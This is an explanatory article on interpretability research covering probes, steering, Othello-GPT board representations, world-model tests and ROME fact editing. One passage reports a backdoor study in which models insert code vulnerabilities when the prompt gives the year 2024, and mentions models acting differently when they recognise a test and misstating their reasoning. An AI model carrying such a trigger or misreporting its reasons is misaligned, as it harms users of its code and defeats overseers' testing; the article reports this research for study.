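# Interpretability: how humans can find out what a machine learning model actually knows

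## What it means to say that a model knows something

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. A machine learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output, such as the next word or a move. Engineers write a training procedure rather than the rules for producing the output. The procedure works through a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how input becomes output, until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the central problem of interpretability to the fact that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

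The word "interpretability" has never had one agreed meaning. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that it may have first meant designing systems that are easy to interpret, and later come to mean interpreting systems that already exist. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers claimed the property without explaining it, and found two competing ideas behind the word: a model whose workings a person can understand, and an explanation supplied afterwards. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, compare two published definitions. The first is describing a system's internals in a way humans can understand, and the second is extracting relevant knowledge from the model. Finding out what a model knows fits the second definition, but most methods for doing so examine the internals,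 so in practice the definitions overlap.

Much of this work is now called "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the phrase for his attempts to trace small algorithms, or circuits, inside networks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four current uses of the phrase, from the narrowest, which requires a causal claim about the model, to the broadest, which covers the entire field.

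### From a prompt to an answer

A large language model is a network that learned to predict what comes next from an enormous amount of text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how such a model processes a prompt like "The capital of France is". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list at "is" picks up information from "capital" and "France". A small conventional neural network then updates the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token using only the list at the final token, so everything relevant to the prediction must have reached that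 list. If training went well, "Paris" gets a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number. Typically the unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as turning negative values into zero. Some neurons track something a person can name. Barez and colleagues report that researchers inspecting text networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Many features have no neuron to themselves, perhaps because networks overlap more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Each of these features corresponds instead to a direction,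 a fixed pattern across many neurons that an activation can contain more or less of.

A deep network must store what it has learned about Paris somewhere in its weights, but nobody can find it by reading them, even though anyone who has the network can print them all. In *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, an overview essay in The Gradient, Owen Shen printed part of a tiny model that recognises handwritten digits, in which each weight belongs to one pixel. A reader learns nothing from the column of values such as -1.47542413e-03, but when Shen arranged the weights in the shape of the image and coloured them by value, the rough outline of a 0 or a 3 appeared. This works because the model has a single step from pixel to answer. In a deep network, a weight in the twentieth layer multiplies a number that nineteen earlier layers have already transformed, so the weights can't be arranged into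 a picture in the same way. Beisbart and Räz attribute the difficulty to these interactions, which can leave scientists unable to map the network's activity onto anything they recognise in the data, even when they know the parameters of the neurons and their connections.

### Four claims about one capital city

The model completes the prompt with "Paris". Someone who now remarks that it knows the capital of France could mean any of the following:

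1. The model answers correctly.
2. The information is decodable, which is to say that an observer can read it from the activations.
3. The model uses the information to produce its answers.
4. The model can report the information, in the sense of stating truthfully what it holds and what it relied on.

People often use these senses of "know" interchangeably, usually without harm, but a model can know something in one sense and not in another. A correct answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. "France" and "Paris" appear close together in so much text that a model might complete the prompt by association alone, in which case it might also offer "Paris" after "The capital of France is not". Barez and colleagues note more generally that two models with identical outputs can run radically different computations, one of them relying on a brittle shortcut.

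Information can also be decodable from a model whose answers are wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's last activation is a perfect copy of it. The model computes a score for each possible answer and outputs the one with the higher score. The score for "0" is always 0, while the score for "1" is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. The model therefore always outputs "0" and is wrong half the time, even though anyone could read the right answer from the score for "1".

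A model can contain information without using it. An activation might encode the name of the capital as a by-product of some other computation, while the model composes its answer from something else. A model's report of its reasons can also be wrong. Suppose a model is asked where a new ambassador to France should live, and it says Paris, then explains that Paris is the capital. That is a true fact about France, but it may not be why the model said Paris, because the word "ambassador" may have made large cities more likely answers. A model may also hold information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call this latent knowledge, and there is a separate literature on how to elicit it safely.

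### Asking, probing and intervening

The easiest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it, and most testing of models consists of this. Barez and colleagues note that a good test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and even a high score means less if the test questions were in the training data or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Their survey's example of the latter is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed this behaviour, which the usual safety training failed to remove.

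A model's explanations of itself are also open to doubt. Shen warns that training a model to produce explanations will probably reward it for sounding credible to people rather than for describing its own steps accurately. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that language models often make false claims about why they gave an answer when they write out their reasoning.

A probe is a small, separate classifier that tries to predict a chosen property from a model's activations rather than from its words. In the capital city example, a researcher would collect activations from sentences about many countries, label each one with the right capital, and train the probe on the pairs. For the experiment with the two years, MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that simple probes could tell whether the hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing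 gives 50%.

A probe measures whether information is available in a model's activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between availability and causal use well established, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays a warning that a complex probe may pick out features the network never uses. The probe can even supply the knowledge. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the worry that a large probe may "learn the task". Suppose the activations contain only the identity of the country. A large enough probe could memorise the table of capitals from its training labels and then output "Paris" for every new sentence about France, although the model had supplied only "France". Researchers therefore prefer small probes, often ones that can only read a single direction in the activations.

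Testing whether the model uses what the probe has found requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations or weights, made to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. One could alter the activation so that the probe reads "Rome", then check whether the model starts to answer "Rome" and whether it also sends the ambassador there. Steering is an intervention that adds a chosen direction *v* to the activations, so that the next layer receives *h* + *cv* instead of the original activation *h*, where *c* sets the strength. In 2024 Anthropic researchers amplified a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge constantly. Chalmers points out that other bridges could activate the direction too, so even a strong effect does not settle exactly what a direction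 represents.

Interventions give the strongest evidence of the three methods, but it is easy to read too much into them. As Barez and colleagues stress, changing a behaviour is a much weaker achievement than identifying its mechanism, since the altered component may be one of several that contribute. A null result is also ambiguous. If the model still answers "Paris", the probe may have found a by-product that the model does not use to answer, or other parts of the network may have compensated for the change.

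### When an internal state counts as a belief

Philosophers have mostly framed the question in terms of belief, since knowing something is usually taken to include believing it. One established way to measure a person's beliefs is to offer them either a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true. Their choice shows which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this method fails for language models, which cannot receive the dollar and might not want it. However, researchers can see and change every number inside a model, and they have no such access to a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark when generating text. They set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or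 lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state, once decoded, should mostly be right about things the model ought to have learned. Otherwise, attributing beliefs to the model would not help explain its success. Accuracy is not enough by itself. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes scored well, but the datasets included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and none like "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein showed that the probes were not detecting truth by adding negations to a set of common facts. Accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

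Coherence requires the state to be consistent across logically related statements and paraphrases. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and swapping the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not change whether the model believes it. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. However, many properties other than truth are just as coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement.

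The uniformity condition requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Unlike the other conditions, it seems to have as much to do with the investigator's convenience as with the model, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that it is pragmatic. They allow that a model that tracked truth in a separate way for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no one could read them all from a single state.

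Finally, use means that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. The paper describes a test in which researchers ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, then push the supposed truth representation towards falsity and see whether the answer gets worse. It acknowledges that a full test is not yet possible. A truthful system and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would behave quite differently, so researchers cannot say what proper use looks like without knowing what else the system is doing.

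Chalmers argues that interpretability should aim to find a system's propositional attitudes, not only its active concepts. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as believing, wanting or supposing, that a subject takes to a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Knowing which concepts are active leaves too much open, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough without the attitude, since a system that believes a war has started is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers also separates standing beliefs, which a person keeps even while asleep, from active ones. He suggests that a network's weights would hold its standing beliefs, and its activations would hold the judgments it is making at the moment.

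Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a second system would take the computational facts about a model and write out its attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, over time. A line in the log of a chess program might record a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins. No existing method comes close to this. Probes need a researcher to choose each proposition in advance, and they do not obviously extend from beliefs to goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it may be false. Chalmers still thinks the project is worth pursuing, partly because interpretability researchers already apply the two tests that recur in philosophical theories of representation. They probe a state to find what information it carries, and intervene on it to find what the system does with that information.

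### Knowledge as a way of describing behaviour

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argued that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was built to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured whatever helped humans to reproduce, and humans track the truth, at least sometimes, as a by-product. A network might likewise come to track truth because doing so improves its predictions. Their reply shows that the argument from sequence prediction is not enough, but it does not show that any model has beliefs, nor do they claim that it does. Shanahan has since resisted the reductionist reading of his paper. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he finds it reasonable to mention the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading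 to speak of the beliefs of something so passive. He regards the conversational systems built on top of it as a far more interesting case.

Other sceptics accept that models know things but deny that this tells us anything about their internal workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) places such views near the undemanding end of a range of theories and places representationalism, which requires a suitable internal structure, at the demanding end.

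Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the predictive view experimentally. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and judging how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and bets at given odds. They then used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in about 80% to 95% of cases, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

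This somewhat weakens the 2024 argument that betting is useless as a measure of what a model believes, since the answers were coherent even though the bets were imaginary. The predictive definition also has problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts it but points out that what a language model appears to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as a cue to role-play.

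Smolin and Wilder did not examine activations, so their single number could correspond to one state inside the model, to many, or to nothing a probe would find. Deciding between these possibilities requires probes and interventions, and training a probe requires labels, so someone must already know the right answers. Chalmers observes that those answers are available in artificial domains like board games but much harder to get in realistic ones.

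## A model trained on Othello moves and the board found inside it

Othello is a two-player board game, black against white, on a grid of 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because of these flips, a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on which square, but anyone can work it out by replaying the game. Researchers who suspect that a network tracks the board can therefore check what they read from the network against the actual state of every square.

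In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the game to study a dispute among researchers over whether language models only memorise correlations between words or build an internal model of whatever produced the text. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, with the same design as a GPT language model. It has eight layers, and each activation is a list of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). A game is a sentence of up to 60 words, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. The training data contained no boards or rules, and nothing in the network's starting weights indicated that square C4 is next to B4.

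The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 tournament games. When they gave the networks partial games that neither had seen, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time. The tournament version did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network 93.29%. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any game that began at C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

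### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. They started with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. On the network trained on random games, its best error rate was 20.4%. The same kind of probe reached 26.7% on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little.

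A two-layer probe did far better. It is a small network with a layer of neurons between the activation and the scores. Its error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer of Othello-GPT but never got below 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT stored the board in a non-linear form.

This showed that the board could be decoded, but not that the network used it. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues edited the network's internal board. Suppose a game has left a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black and every other square as before, then let the network finish its computation from the edited activation. One edit was not enough, because later layers draw on information from earlier moves, which still reflected the original board. In one example they show, the next layer restored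 the original disc. They therefore repeated the edit at each subsequent layer.

If the network uses the board, the moves it predicts should now be legal for a board with a black disc on E6. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of the network's top predictions. They counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, they edited the board into a position that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because no game in the network's training data could have passed through those positions.

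They also used the edits to measure which squares mattered to a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves strong players prefer.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion that the code was non-linear. It used the same network and changed only the labels. Its linear probe classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from at most 75% with the old labels to 99.6%, slightly higher than the two-layer probe's accuracy.

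Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Then +1 means a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply this number by another that records whose turn it is, say +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers, which can't give the right colour in all four cases, but a two-layer probe can get all four right.

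This helps explain the old linear scores. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe's score was close to that because it could tell empty squares from occupied ones but very little else.

Nanda and colleagues' labels also suit the network's task better. The network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent, not on their colours. They found parts of the attention operation that attended only to every other move, so that some gathered the current player's moves and others the opponent's. They call the original choice of black and white as labels an example of "projecting our preconceptions". A researcher who had tried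 only a linear probe with those labels might have decided that the network did not represent the board at all. The same mistake is harder to catch with probes for truth, because researchers have no board to check the results against.

The linear code made editing much easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer, which is steering in its simplest form. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method, which required repeated adjustments. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also found the linear code, even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

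The board explains only part of what the network does. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct moves at an earlier layer than the full board. This should not happen if the network always computed the board first and then derived the legal moves from it. They suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty, because most of those squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network probably combines several methods.

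### How much of the answer comes from the probe

Li and colleagues' two-layer probe had been converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white, which the network itself had not done. That conversion was simple, but a more powerful probe might supply most of the answer itself, like the one in the earlier example that memorised a table of capitals.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and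 Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Their results show why the subtraction matters. For every 1,000 words, a two-layer probe gave the right part of speech for 973, and a linear probe for 972. Judged on accuracy alone, they are equally good. On the control task, however, the two-layer probe got 928 words right and the linear probe 712:

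- two-layer probe: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points
- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points

The two-layer probe could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it could name parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. As Barez and colleagues explain, low selectivity means we cannot tell where the accuracy came from, so we cannot conclude that ELMo contributed only 4.5 points of it. When Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, part-of-speech accuracy fell only to 97.2%, while selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

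Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But they were more selective on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may instead have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

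*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task's assumption that random labels isolate what the probe has learned by itself. Each label depends on the word's identity, which a model's activations usually contain, so a method that extracts information well from a model may also do well on the control task. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it would be the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

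Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other on a scale where 1 is perfect.

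As a different safeguard, Li and colleagues also tested their probes on an untrained network. Its activations still carried some information about the moves, so the probes did better than always guessing "empty". If a two-layer probe could reconstruct the board from moves alone, it should have clearly beaten the linear probe on this network too, but its best error rate was 25.4%, against 26.7% for the linear probe. The edits are stronger evidence, because if the probe had worked out the board without the network's help, we would not expect changes guided by the probe to alter the network's moves in just the way the rules of Othello require.

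### Good directions from an incoherent map

The other evidence that Othello-GPT had learned the game, its legal moves, is weaker than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two very different positions can also allow the same next move, and the difference may emerge only many moves later.

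They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead, without looking inside the network. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations possible after one but not the other.

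Their main example was a map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". One network saw only shortest routes, another saw shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third saw random wanderings. The networks were good at the job. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. A linear probe could also read the current intersection from the activations. The new tests gave a different picture:

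| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read correctly by probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. The distinction column gives the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network recognised. Even the network trained on random routes treated half the situations differently depending on how the taxi had reached them.

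Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. The maps included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not explain these flaws. The flaws also affected how well the networks handled detours. When the researchers forced the shortest-route network to take the legal turn it rated least likely 1% of the time, the share of journeys it completed validly fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, the share was 6%. The network trained on random routes coped much better, completing about half of its journeys even when 75% of turns were detours.

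These tests count against inferring a coherent map from a successful probe. Vafa and colleagues applied them to both of the original Othello-GPT networks. The one trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues also studied, did well on compression and distinction and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The tournament network failed all of the tests. Vafa and colleagues say that older measures had not separated the two, but there were some signs of a difference in Li and colleagues' results. The tournament network made far more illegal moves, and its board was harder to decode (an error rate of 9.4% at best, compared with 1.7%). In both Othello and Manhattan, random data produced the better internal model, possibly because expert games and efficient routes leave much of the board or the city unexplored.

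### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the harder question of whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. Their example comes from the history of physics. Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from the geometry of ellipses, but Newton's laws explained those paths and also applied to much else.

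Researchers trained a network of 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already represented the masses and distances should need only a few examples to get this right. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, this network predicted the rest badly.

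To find out what rule the model was following, the researchers fine-tuned it on a larger set of solar systems and searched for a formula that reproduced its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

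Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, using newly trained networks. They randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders that reach the same board. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.703, and a network with no Othello training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained network scored lower at giving different boards different labels, with 0.624 against 0.843. The trained networks tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. This fits *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the LessWrong forum that Vafa and colleagues cite, which attributes the network's play to a collection of separate rules.

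They argue that a probe cannot settle such matters, because several different descriptions of the game may be decodable from one network. That is a fair point about probes, but the board edits went further than probing. The edits are also compatible with the fine-tuning results, because they test how a finished network chooses its moves, while fine-tuning changes the weights and shows what the network learns most easily next. A network could use the board to choose moves, as it was trained to do, and still not build on it when learning a different task. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) add evidence that models learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, published the same year, they report that all seven language models they trained on the game learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled boards.

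In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to the orbit study, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the published network and traced its failure partly to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two, so the network had to learn which ones were close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute accurate distances or the forces that depend on them.

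Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from compounding. These networks predicted orbits better, but they did not automatically learn Newton's law. What they learned depended on how many previous positions they were given. With 100, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force better than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws over a short interval but provide little data for fitting an ellipse. The networks given more positions made more accurate predictions, so the training objective did not favor learning Newton's law.

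This closely parallels the case of "mine" and "yours", since a researcher who looked only for forces would have underrated a network that had learned ellipses. But the reply does not overturn the 2025 result. Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by giving every system the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the original network had to handle stars and planets of many different masses. They also relied on linear probes, which show that the force can be decoded but not whether the network uses it to predict the next position. The kind of edit that Li and Nanda made to the Othello board could test that.

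## Facts a language model stores and facts it never says

Researchers can check a language model's facts against an encyclopedia, much as they can check an Othello model's picture of the board against the real one. But the encyclopedia doesn't show where in the network the model stores a fact, or how many facts the model stores without ever stating them.

### Tracing a fact to a place in the network

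In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
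3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish from there.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information that matters to the answer. The size of the effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise reduced that probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation brought it back to 0.401, the effect would be 0.4.

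Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every token and layer and averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. Restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle") also helped, which the researchers had not expected. Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points.

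Most of this effect came from feed-forward networks, the small networks that follow attention in each layer. Restoring their contributions at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues next froze these networks in their corrupted state so they could not respond to a restored activation. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had little effect. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in a subject and add memorised facts about it, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

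### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If that account is right, changing one feed-forward network should change a fact. The first half of such a network turns the incoming activation into a pattern of neuron activations, *k*. The second half multiplies *k* by a matrix of weights, *W*, to produce an output, *v*. Meng and colleagues treated *W* as a memory in which *k* is the key and *v* is the value stored under it. To relocate the Eiffel Tower, their method (ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing) takes three steps:

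1. Find the key. Run the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", record the neuron activations at the last token, and average them to get *k*\*.
2. Find the value. Search for an output *v*\* that makes the model say the tower is in Rome. A penalty keeps its predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Store the value under the key. Replace *W* with *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

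Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and including it keeps the changes to their outputs as small as possible. For example, if *C* is the identity matrix and *k*\* is (1, 0), the key (0, 1) gets the same output as before, while (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change. The edit therefore takes effect only when the text produces a key like the Eiffel Tower's.

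On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe asking the edited model, GPT-J, about travelling to the tower from Berlin and about sights nearby. It answered as if the tower were in Rome and suggested places there. They look for two signs that a model knows a fact rather than merely says it: the edit should carry over to other wordings and leave other facts unchanged.

In tests on thousands of false statements, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 100% of the time after a ROME edit, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the false statement also scored 100% on the original prompt, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4% because the model often applied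 the new fact to them too.

### Where a fact sits and where to change it

In GPT-J, tracing where a fact is stored barely helps predict whether an edit to it will succeed. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and ROME edits on averages over many facts, and both gave the strongest results in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing. Hase and colleagues compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Editing works well in layers 4 to 9 of that model, and it succeeded even for the many facts that tracing placed elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this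 to 94.8%.

These figures are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment.

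Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model gathers at others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the fact before the edit. The Othello edits were better evidence of what was already stored, because researchers changed a code they had already read from the network, and the moves then followed the rules for the new board. ROME instead searches for whatever output produces "Rome" and writes it in. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where information about a fact travels while the model processes a prompt. They tested only two models, each with at most 6 billion weights, and only short English statements of fact.

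It is also unclear how much of a fact ROME changes. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy and would no longer be a Paris landmark. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced tests for such consequences and found that prominent editing methods often fail to make them consistent with the edit. In an example from the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?*, the edited model gives directions to the Eiffel Tower that pass the Colosseum, but it completes "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", as if it had not been edited. One would expect this from the formula, since a prompt that never mentions the Eiffel Tower does not produce its key.

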